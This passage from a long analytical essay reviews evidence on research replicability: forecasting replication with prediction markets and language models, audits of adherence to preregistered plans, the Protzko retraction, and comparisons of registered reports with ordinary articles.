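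Earlier work was more promising. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on past replication projects. The models predicted about 70% of outcomes correctly, both on held-out studies from those projects and in a preregistered test on Camerer's replications of experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. SCORE's claims came from many more fields and journals, which may have made them harder to predict.

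### The public competition

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to forecast replication results with any automated method, including language models. Teams received past replication results for training, then the text of new claims and, where available, their effect sizes and p-values. They could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only the best set counted, which slightly inflates the results.

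| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2025) | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points more than bottom fifth | – |
| 2 (early 2026) | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 (August 2026) | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

In round 1, every team's forecasts scored better than random numbers, which score 0.33 on average, but worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The outcomes were not yet public, so no model could have retrieved them.

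The Center for Open Science then released the round 1 outcomes for training. In round 2, both abilities improved and every team beat the baseline. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the preprint on these two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The extra training data are a plausible reason, but seven of the teams were new, and the returning teams could have changed their methods.

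Round 3 used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, 2026) attributes the weaker scores more to poor calibration than to poor ranking. The models still separated strong claims from weak ones, but the claims they rated almost certain to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The models may also have assumed an overall replication rate about ten percentage points too high. That error alone would add only 0.01 to the score of an otherwise calibrated forecaster, so it can explain a near miss but not the worst scores.

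The 61% and 29% are encouraging but imprecise, because a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight and the 15 teams whose results were pooled all judged the same 41 outcomes.

The Center for Open Science says that models must consistently score below 0.20 before they are a realistic way to evaluate research. Experts don't reliably meet that standard either, since the markets run by Chandrashekar and colleagues scored 0.22.

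### What language models may already know

A language model may have been trained on reports of a replication, in which case it is recalling the result rather than forecasting it. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the original effect appeared in their answers. Researchers had already tried to replicate all 14, so the results could have been in the training data. The evidence would be weak even without that problem. The best model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 77%. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so predicting success every time would have scored 78%, if F1 counts replication as the positive outcome.

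*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which covers prediction-market questions in general, looks for leaked answers by comparing a model's accuracy on questions settled before and after its training data end. It also checks whether the model's answers to the older questions are more extreme. The safest method is to use only results that were unpublished when training ended.

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 preregistered survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. But the correlation would still have been 0.85 if every predicted effect had been twice as large, so it measures something closer to ranking than to calibration.

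*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) also tested how accurately AI models forecast the size of effects. The models read each study's preregistration, without web access, and forecast effects that first became public after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a word in the walking study. The error was low partly because many of the real effects were small. But its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

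Vivalt also asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 papers that passed the initial screening, but did flag some in papers excluded because their findings were already public. This is good evidence that the models were forecasting rather than recalling results. But they were forecasting the first results of new studies, and a model that can do that may not be as good at spotting published claims that benefited from luck or p-hacking. Forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer protocols, so a detailed preregistration may help forecasters as well as readers who want to check the paper against its plan.

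### Why forecasts still need replications

Forecasting still requires replications to settle the bets and to train and test the models. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many studies and then replicating a random subset, so that traders have a reason to take every market seriously. Alternatively, researchers can use the prices to choose which studies to replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used such a market to choose among 41 studies. But if researchers tested only the doubtful claims, nobody would learn how often the trusted ones fail, so some studies should still be chosen at random.

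Forecasting models may also rely on features that have little to do with whether a claim is true. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people trade alongside software agents on 30 SCORE claims. The agents used 41 features of each paper, including details of its authors, journal and funding. Such features may predict replication well while nobody is trying to influence the forecast. If journals used forecasts to choose papers, authors could copy the style and reporting of papers that score well, and p-hackers would have a reason to aim for p-values below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The competition can't show how accurate models would be under those conditions, because the researchers who made the claims did not know that a model would score their work.

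Even a good forecast is an average over similar papers, so a paper with a coding error gets the same score as one without it if the model can't distinguish them. Forecasts are more useful for deciding which claims to check. Suppose half of 1,000 claims would fail and there is money to replicate 200. Choosing at random would expose about 100 failures. If the models were as accurate as in round 3, choosing the 200 lowest-rated claims would expose 142. But 78 of the 200 highest-rated claims would also fail, and nobody could tell which ones without testing them.

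## Comparisons of preregistered and other studies

Preregistered studies tend to have larger samples than similar studies without a plan, but a comparison of matched psychology studies found no sign of less p-hacking in the preregistered ones. Many plans are too vague to rule much out. Authors often depart from their plans without telling readers, and journals rarely check papers against them. When two critics read the plan behind a celebrated paper on good research practice, they found it described a different study, and the journal retracted the paper.

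### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Medicine made registration compulsory before most other fields, which allows a before-and-after comparison. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

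Registering a trial before publication is a weaker commitment than registering it before it starts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of the investigators registered after their trials had started.

The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to present those results as their main finding, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. But nobody knows how many of the earlier investigators had switched outcomes in this way.

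Other changes around 2000 are the main confounder. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the drop. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new drug less room to help. The Institute also took a direct part in running nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change.

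### Matched studies in psychology

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had all earned a journal badge or a $1,000 prize, and each was paired with an unregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same sources. The comparison excluded registered reports.

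| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Tests with an error that changes the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Chance could easily explain the first three differences, but not the last two. The larger samples give preregistered studies more power. The 2015 psychology project found an average correlation of 0.20 in its replications. If that is the true correlation, a study of 116 people has about 58% power and a study of 216 has about 84%. In Vu and Faridani's model, replications fail because of low power, so preregistered findings might replicate more often even if their authors p-hack just as much.

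Two problems weaken the null result for positive findings. The 99% confidence interval is wide, allowing a share of anywhere from about 55% to 79% in the preregistered studies, and the two percentages count different things. For a preregistered study, van den Akker and colleagues counted the first result reported for each registered hypothesis. The other studies had no registered hypotheses, so the team counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that are probably null more often. Researchers who looked only at the first hypothesis in ordinary psychology papers have found support for it more than 90% of the time.

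Publication bias can also hide a benefit of preregistration. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, honest testing gave 125 significant results and flexible testing gave 350. If journals published only significant results, every published result would be positive under either method, and a comparison like this one would show no difference. Actual publication bias is weaker, since about a third of the results in both groups were not positive, so it would shrink a difference without necessarily hiding it.

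The main confounder is that researchers chose whether to preregister. If careful researchers preregister more often, preregistered studies should look better even if preregistration has no effect, which makes the null result more disappointing. But researchers may also preregister when they are already confident of the answer, perhaps after a successful pilot, which would raise the share of positive results among preregistered studies.

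Earlier comparisons had found smaller effects in preregistered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, reported a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, point out that the preregistered sample included registered reports. Registered reports can't explain the whole difference, because only 16 of the 89 preregistered effects came from studies labelled as such, and the other 73 still averaged 0.22. A more likely problem is that Schäfer and Schwarz did not match studies by topic. If preregistration is more common in areas of psychology where effects are small, it will seem to reduce effect sizes.

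### Economics trials with and without an analysis plan

The American Economic Association's trial registry asks researchers for basic details and lets them choose whether to attach an analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to separate the effect of a plan from the effect of registration. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. The trials' researchers had registered 83 of these studies before the trial ended, and had attached a plan to 44.

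Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking with a caliper test, which compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below it. These numbers should be similar if researchers and journals ignore the threshold. Registered and unregistered trials had similar results on this test. Among registered trials, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers had attached a plan. The gap appeared only at the 5% threshold and not at 10%.

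They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a nonsignificant one. The ratio was 1.38 for registered trials with a plan, 2.09 for registered trials without one, and 1.67 for unregistered trials.

In this study, trials with a plan look good mainly in comparison with trials that were registered without one, which look worse than unregistered trials. When Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had a plan with all the others, the caliper test showed no significant difference between trials with a plan and unregistered trials. The study therefore gives weaker support than people often claim for the conclusion that plans work and registration alone doesn't. Trials registered without a plan may look worse because researchers who register only to meet a journal's requirement, and write as little as possible, are also the least careful about their analysis.

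Conscientiousness is the main confounder here, since researchers decided for themselves whether to write a plan. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for journal, year and several author characteristics, but could not adjust for conscientiousness. They also warn that the association between plans and less p-hacking might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. There was also little p-hacking to prevent, because randomised trials in economics show less of it than other methods.

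Their review of earlier work includes a result that seems to conflict with the heart trials. In an unpublished study, Fang and Humphreys (2015) compared published p-values from before and after medical journals began to require registration, and found no change near the significance thresholds. Both findings could be right, because switching from a null outcome to a strongly significant one would not necessarily affect the p-values near those thresholds.

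### Animal experiments

*Preregistration Works* (2026) compares 22 papers on preregistered animal experiments with 13 other papers by the same authors and 20 from the same journals. Reporting quality, scored from 0 to 1 against a standard checklist for animal research, averaged 0.79 in the preregistered papers, 0.64 in the authors' other papers and 0.59 in the papers from the same journals. The preregistered studies also had a lower risk of bias, for instance in how researchers assigned animals to groups.

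In their public review, *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026) objected to the study's title. The sample is small, and teams that volunteer to preregister may already report their work more carefully. Comparing papers by the same authors partly addresses this problem, but a team may preregister its best-planned experiments, and reporting standards have risen over time. The study is fair evidence that preregistered papers tend to be clearer, but it did not test whether their findings are more often true.

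The reviewers also thought the paper gave too little emphasis to its results on adherence to preregistered plans. Preregistered plans and published papers were inconsistent on 28.2% of the points compared. Mody and colleagues cite 21.5% for undisclosed deviations and 3.4% for justified ones. If all three percentages are shares of the same total, as seems likely, authors did not disclose about three-quarters of the inconsistencies.

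### Disclosed and hidden departures from a plan

Departing from a plan is not necessarily wrong. Van den Akker and colleagues had planned to count all the registered hypotheses in their sample, but then realised that some predicted no effect, which made the comparison with unregistered studies unfair. They left those hypotheses out. Readers can judge the change for themselves because they explained it and also reported the planned analysis, which gave nearly the same answer.

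If researchers depart from a preregistered plan for a legitimate reason but don't disclose it, someone who reads only the paper can't distinguish that change from one made because the researchers disliked the result. Audits of adherence therefore need to record whether deviations were disclosed as well as whether they occurred.

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared the 27 preregistered studies that earned a badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017 with their plans. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine (36%) disclosed none. For the journal's 2024 and 2025 articles, the reproduction teams found no disclosure in 17 of 42 cases (40%), so the share that disclose nothing has hardly changed.

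Peter Clayson and colleagues checked how closely electroencephalography (EEG) studies, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, followed their registered plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, they found 385 preregistrations and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 (16%) matched their plans on all eight points checked, such as sample size and rules for excluding data. On average, the papers matched about 60% of their plans. If the mismatches had been spread randomly across papers, only one or two papers would have matched on all eight points, so some authors seem to follow their plans closely while others largely ignore them.

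Clayson thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they assume won't affect the result. He does not suspect fraud. The researchers may usually be right, but EEG analysis involves many such steps, and Clayson says nobody really knows how much most of them matter.

In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported in 67 medical trials in five leading journals with those the investigators had specified in advance. They found discrepancies serious enough to need correcting in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, so readers may never learn of discrepancies even when outsiders do the checking for free.

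Some preregistrations describe outcomes too vaguely to limit what researchers can report. Brodeur and colleagues found that some economists had registered outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices", each of which could cover dozens of measures. Registering "health outcomes" instead of "incidence of cardiac arrest" would similarly let a researcher report whichever illness improved. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear evidence that trials with specific outcomes had less p-hacking at the 5% threshold, though with 83 registered trials they could have missed a modest effect.

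Authors can also leave planned conditions and outcomes out of their papers. Annie Franco and colleagues, whose work Brodeur and colleagues describe, examined survey experiments for which the full questionnaires were on file. About 40% of the published studies omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one outcome.

### Registered hypotheses that never led to public results

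In *Beyond Publication Bias*, a study from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) listed more than 5,000 hypotheses from 318 trials in the American Economic Association's registry. They searched for results eight to nine years after registration and found public results for 42% of the hypotheses.

Of the results that were found, 64% were null, a much higher share than in the psychology comparison. This suggests that economists who run registered trials are fairly willing to report null results, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the missing results are nulls that researchers chose not to report. A null result can still get little attention once it is public, for example if it appears only in a late table of a paper on another topic.

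To find out why the rest were missing, the team ran an experiment on the authors. One group got a blank form for their results and an email encouraging them to report. A second got a form that the team had filled in with each hypothesis and the closest result it could find. A third got the filled-in form and an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500.

The blank form produced no additional results. The completed form raised the share of hypotheses with public results by about six percentage points, and offering help did not raise it further. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues report that the authors contacted this way supplied estimates for 10% of the missing hypotheses and explanations for another 16%. The new results were null about as often as those already public. This is some evidence that the missing results are not mostly nulls, although authors may have been more likely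 to send results they didn't mind sharing.

Authors often had mundane reasons for not reporting planned results. For about half of the hypotheses they explained, they had no data, because the intervention never took place or nobody collected the measurements. For another fifth, they had the data but had not yet analyzed it. Kasy and Spiess's rule of assuming the worst about a missing planned result would deter authors from hiding results, but it would be unfair to many authors in the Berkeley study. By adding a one-line note to the registry, they could avoid suspicion and let others know that the hypothesis is still untested.

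Most of the missing hypotheses remain unexplained. Weech (2026), in *Research-grade AI*, adds that AI tools that learn from or summarise published papers have the same gap, because the papers never included the missing results.

### The Protzko retraction

None of these comparisons directly tests whether preregistered findings are more likely to be true. A November 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by John Protzko and colleagues, including the executive director of the Center for Open Science, seemed to come close. Over six years, four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then repeated each other's studies, using preregistration, large samples and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded. UC Santa Barbara's announcement quoted a description of the work as "an existence proof" that new findings can replicate at a very high rate. *Survey on attitudes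 and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cited the 86% as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can drastically raise the replication rate.

The design could not show that the practices caused the high replication rate, because all 16 effects went through them and there was no comparison group without them. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer made this objection soon after publication, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). The high rate might have come from the large samples alone, or from choosing effects that had already looked strong in pilot studies.

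Bak-Coleman and Devezer also read the registered plan. The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* describes the plan as one for a study of the "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon could make it weaker in later studies. This would have been an extraordinary discovery, but the data did not support it. The paper's authors had moved most of those null results to the supplement and built the article around replicability, using measures and analyses that they had not registered.

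The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice cited, among other problems, "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the paper for the investigation. The paper also reported that the pilot studies were preregistered, but Hullman searched for those preregistrations and found only a handful.

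The editors objected to what the authors told readers. Changing the topic would have been legitimate if the authors had disclosed it. They could have reported the failed prediction in the main text and presented the replication rate as an unplanned finding.

Some readers thought the retraction was harsh. Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, agreed that the problems were real but pointed out that many published papers have similar problems and are not retracted. Another commenter was uneasy that reviewers had raised several of the issues before publication, yet the journal accepted the paper and then cited the same issues as grounds for retracting it.

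The plan was on a public website the whole time, but the authors, reviewers and editors still let a false statement about it into print. It became decisive evidence once Bak-Coleman and Devezer read it. Without a dated record of the original question, they could have argued that the conclusions were too strong, but they would have struggled to show that the study had begun as something else. If experts on preregistration can misdescribe their own plan in a leading journal, a preregistration badge on an ordinary paper is weak evidence that its authors followed theirs.

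### The 2026 dispute over what preregistration is worth

In 2026 the psychologist Luke Conway cited the null result from the 193 pairs and asked whether science should give up on preregistration. Defenders of preregistration sent him their best evidence, and he replied in October with *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (Conway, 2026). He concedes that preregistration can serve a small but useful purpose, but he still thinks that its advocates exaggerate the replication crisis and hold preregistration to a lower standard of proof than they demand of everyone else.

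He is right that there is little evidence of less p-hacking in preregistered studies. But when he describes the matched comparison as showing that preregistration did not improve scientific reporting, he leaves out that the preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included power analyses. SCORE's results also show that the crisis is real, although much of it may come from low power and publication bias rather than p-hacking.

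Gelman (2025), in *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking*, takes a position between the two camps. He preregisters some of his studies and simulates data before collecting any, because doing so helps him develop his hypotheses and explain his work. In his view, preregistration makes bad science harder to do but doesn't turn it into good science. This case for preregistration doesn't depend on evidence that it reduces p-hacking, but it is a poor argument for making preregistration compulsory.

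The sharpest disagreement is over older research. Conway complains that many advocates of preregistration would give one preregistered study more weight than 500 others. Conway was reacting partly to Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who had set aside hundreds of studies of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) in favour of one failed preregistered replication.

The error rates used earlier suggest a much smaller advantage. A planned replication with 90% power is about ten times as likely to fail if the effect is false as if it is true. A significant result from an original study with 80% power and a 30% false-positive rate is about 2.7 times as likely if the effect is true. Two or three such results would cancel the failed replication. If the original authors had used all four of the freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated, it would take about eight.

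Hidden null results would weaken the older studies further, but only to a limited extent. With a false-positive rate of 30%, researchers would need nearly 1,700 attempts to get 500 significant results for an effect that does not exist. A flaw shared by all the studies would be a better reason to distrust a literature of that size, and a preregistered study with the same design would have the same flaw.

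Even the modest advantage in this calculation depends on the authors having written a specific replication plan and followed it. The audits suggest that readers can't assume either, so they should compare the plan with the paper before giving a preregistered study extra weight.

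## Comparisons and trials of registered reports

Registered reports support far fewer of their hypotheses than ordinary articles do. Comparisons of preregistered and unregistered psychology studies have not found a gap nearly as large. But researchers chose which studies to submit as registered reports, so some of the gap between registered reports and ordinary articles may come from the hypotheses they chose to test. Randomised trials could help settle this, but they have been hard to run.

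### How often the first hypothesis is supported

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary psychology articles from 2013 to 2018. They drew the ordinary articles at random from those containing a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". In each article they coded only the first stated hypothesis, however broad or narrow. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) reports their main result, that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of registered reports.

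The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) cites this comparison as a sign that the format is "effective at eliminating bias", which is too strong. Many registered reports are replications, and about half of published findings fail to replicate. But replications explain only about six points of the 52-point gap, since leaving them out raises the figure for registered reports to about 50% and barely changes the one for ordinary articles.

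Authors may also choose the format for risky hypotheses because in-principle acceptance protects them if the result is null. This could explain why the share of supported hypotheses is low in registered reports, but not why it is so high in ordinary articles. If 80% of the hypotheses in ordinary articles were true and the studies had 80% power, honest testing and complete publication would support about 65% of them. On those assumptions, p-hacking, rewritten hypotheses and unpublished null results would account for 31 points of the remaining gap, and riskier hypotheses for about 15. Even if every hypothesis in ordinary articles were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them, well short of 96%.

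Scheel and colleagues' two samples also came mostly from different journals, with only three journals supplying articles of both kinds. Journals that offer registered reports may demand more of their ordinary articles too. Looking only at the first hypothesis may also widen the gap, because researchers can put their most successful prediction first in an ordinary article but have to follow the order in their plan in a registered report.

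### A closer match

O'Mahony's own comparison deals with both problems. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports, from psychology and related fields such as neuroscience and health, with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period that were as similar as possible in topic, design, population and sample size. O'Mahony rated 93% of the matches as somewhat or very relevant, and coded every hypothesis instead of only the first. After articles with no identifiable hypothesis were excluded, 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles remained.

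| Average share of an article's hypotheses | Registered reports | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 35% | 62% |
| Fully or partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Not supported | 51% | 17% |
| Support unclear | 3% | 6% |

O'Mahony describes these results as very similar to those of Scheel and colleagues, citing medians of 50% and 100% for full or partial support. But the averages differ by 32 points, compared with 52 in Scheel and colleagues. The gap may be smaller because closer matching removed some differences between journals, or because counting every hypothesis diluted the successes that authors put first. Either way, 32 points is still a large gap, and it is the safer figure to quote.

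The coders knew which articles were registered reports, and O'Mahony did not preregister the study because the coding scheme was still changing. Both left room for bias in judging whether a vague hypothesis was supported. Vague hypotheses were common in both formats. On average, 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in an ordinary article. Reviewing plans in advance should have made hypotheses clearer in registered reports. One explanation for the similar figures is that researchers can write the hypotheses in an ordinary article after seeing the results, which makes them look clear. Another is that reviewers of registered reports let vague predictions through, leaving researchers some freedom to decide later what counts as support.

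The label "registered report" is also unreliable. O'Mahony dropped 40 articles from the wider collection because a medical journal gave "registered report" numbers to any paper with a published protocol, whether or not the journal had promised to publish the results. Averages across genuine registered reports also mix strict and loose versions of the format. In a 2021 census of journal policies, Amanda Montoya and colleagues found that only about 40% of the journals offering the format set a requirement for statistical power, and just over half required authors to register the accepted plan in an outside repository.

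### Registered reports and preregistration alone

Van den Akker and colleagues found almost the same share of positive results in preregistered and unregistered studies. Their sample left out registered reports, so the contrast with O'Mahony's 32-point difference suggests that accepting papers before the results are known has an effect that preregistration alone does not. The size of the contrast is uncertain because the two projects counted hypotheses differently. Its direction is what we would expect if journals' preference for positive results is a large part of the problem, since ordinary preregistration leaves that preference in place.

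A small part of O'Mahony's thesis compares 12 registered reports with 12 preregistered ordinary articles in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, checking the hypotheses in each paper against its plan. A paper counted as showing signs of HARKing if the authors had changed the meaning of a hypothesis, added one or removed one. Some of the preregistered articles showed these signs, but none of the registered reports did. Finding none in only 12 registered reports is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. Stage 2 reviewers have to check that the hypotheses are unchanged, so the result mostly confirms that they make this check.

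Nobody has that job for an ordinary preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) examined 134 preregistered sports science articles that stated a hypothesis. The preregistration contained no hypothesis for 80 of them and a different hypothesis for another 13. Some of those authors may have had a prediction in mind and not written it down, but a reader can't tell.

The few registered reports in Schäfer and Schwarz's sample had an average correlation of 0.18, close to that of the other preregistered studies, so effect sizes are of little help in comparing the two formats.

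Even when a journal accepts a study in advance, a null result may still have less influence than a positive one. Registered reports receive about as many citations as ordinary articles overall, but O'Mahony found that within each format, papers with more supported hypotheses were cited more.

### The parapsychology journal

The oldest comparison comes from parapsychology, which studies effects that most scientists think do not exist. In a 1974 lecture, Martin Johnson proposed that researchers should write their paper before doing the experiment, leaving out only the results and their interpretation. They would send it to an editor and begin the experiment only once the editor had promised to publish the paper whatever the results. Johnson and his colleague Sybo Schouten then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which adopted a version of this policy in 1976 and published studies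 accepted in advance alongside ordinary ones until 1993.

Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) re-examined these papers in *Registered reports: an early example and analysis*. An assistant removed the front pages, which showed whether the journal had accepted a study in advance, and put the papers in random order. Two of the researchers then coded the results without knowing which studies had been accepted in advance. They excluded 19 of the 110 experiments, mostly because the original authors had described a flaw that undermined the experiment.

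| | Accepted in advance | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 25 | 35 |
| Experiments | 31 | 60 |
| Hypotheses tested | 131 | 232 |
| Significant results | 11 (8.4%) | 66 (28.4%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.0–16.8% | 21.5–36.4% |

The difference remained significant after Wiseman and colleagues accounted for several hypotheses coming from the same experiment. Neither the type of psychic ability tested nor the date of publication explained it.

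In ordinary psychology, nobody knows how many hypotheses are true, or therefore what share of results should be positive. If psychic ability does not exist, 5% of the results in this journal should have been positive. The rate for studies accepted in advance was close to 5%, and its confidence interval includes that figure. The rate for the other studies was near the 30.9% that Simmons and colleagues got in simulations with three kinds of flexibility.

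Selective publication could produce a 28.4% rate of significant results without flexible analysis, but only if it were severe. If 5% of honest tests gave significant results and all of those were published, about seven out of eight null results would have to be missing. The journal's editors had said they wanted null results, so they are unlikely to have rejected that many, though authors may not have submitted them.

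Wiseman and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial. Researchers chose whether to submit a plan, and those who did may have run tighter experiments, with fewer ways for information to reach participants by ordinary means. As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, nobody kept the original plans, so no one can check whether the researchers followed them. If the policy did cause the difference, it did so without the second round of review that makes a modern registered report binding.

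### What reviewers think of registered reports

Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether registered reports improve the quality of studies as well as changing which results are published. According to the Center for Open Science, 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics in the same journals. Each researcher read one article of each kind in random order. They rated the introduction and method on eight criteria before seeing the results, then rated the results and discussion on seven more, and gave four further ratings after reading the title and abstract.

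Registered reports had higher average ratings than ordinary articles on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the method and analysis and for the overall quality of the paper. They were slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and on these two criteria the results were also compatible with a small advantage for ordinary articles. This is some evidence against the worry that advance review makes research dull.

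Soderberg and colleagues tried to hide which articles were registered reports, but O'Mahony notes that most reviewers guessed correctly, so those who admired the format could have given it better marks. However, reviewers who said they were sceptical or neutral about the format also rated registered reports more highly, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. The Center, which ran the study, promotes registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, an article that argues for registered reports in preclinical neuroscience, concludes only that they are at least no worse than standard articles and may be better in some respects.

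As with the preregistered animal experiments, comparing articles by the same authors doesn't rule out that researchers save the format for their best-planned projects. But advance review could plausibly improve a study. If a reviewer of the walking study notices before anyone has been tested that the word list is too easy, the psychologist can write a harder one. In ordinary review, she can only mention the problem in her discussion section.

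Soderberg and colleagues also found that registered reports had larger median samples and shared more data and materials. Pepijn Obels and colleagues (2020) found that other people could more often reproduce the results of registered reports from the shared data and code.

### Whether their findings should replicate more often

These comparisons count results, rate papers or rerun analyses. None tests the findings on new data, and a lower share of positive results doesn't by itself show that the positive ones are more reliable.

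Theory suggests that findings from registered reports should replicate more often than those from published papers in general. About half of the registered reports that were not replications supported their first hypothesis. If these studies had 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, then about 53% of their hypotheses and 95% of their significant findings were true. Replications of those findings with 90% power should succeed about 86% of the time, compared with the 49% that SCORE found for published papers in general. The true figure would be lower if the effects were smaller than the researchers planned for, or if the journal had not insisted on high power.

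Researchers could test this with only about 35 replications of each kind, which would give 90% power to tell a rate of 86% from one of 49%. They would have to match the claims by field and type of study, and choose positive findings at random instead of picking the easiest to repeat.

### Assigning the format at random

The comparisons of published articles cannot fully separate the effect of the registered report format from the choices of the people who use it. Soderberg and colleagues therefore called for a randomised trial. The National Science Foundation funded the Center for Open Science to run one in collaboration with journals, according to the grant record on HigherGov, a website that lists US government awards. The award has grown from $207,784 to $750,000.

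Authors have to accept random assignment while they are still planning their study, because by the time a journal receives a finished manuscript it is too late for a registered report. They may care a great deal about which format they get.

One of the projects under the grant avoids this problem by using data that researchers want early. The Global Flourishing Study surveys about 240,000 people in 22 countries, and each wave of its data becomes public a year after its first release. Researchers can get a wave sooner if they file a preregistration or submit a Stage 1 registered report. The Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* invites them to be randomly assigned to one of the two. The Center then surveys them every three months about their project's progress.

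This is the right comparison for finding out what registered reports add to preregistration, but participants assigned to a registered report only have to make a serious attempt at one, and can switch to another route if it goes badly. If many switch, the two groups will end up doing much the same thing, and the trial will underestimate any real benefit. The trial is also mainly about timelines and researchers' experiences, and every project analyses the same survey, so its results would provide little evidence about laboratory experiments or about whether the projects' findings are true.

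Random assignment would not remove the problem of risky hypotheses either, because participants write their plans after they learn which format they have been assigned. Someone assigned a registered report may decide to test a bolder idea because a null result would no longer prevent publication. More null results in that group could then result from less bias, bolder hypotheses or both. To distinguish these explanations, a trial would have to record each researcher's hypotheses before assigning the format, then track every hypothesis, whether or not the results were published.

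### Registered revisions

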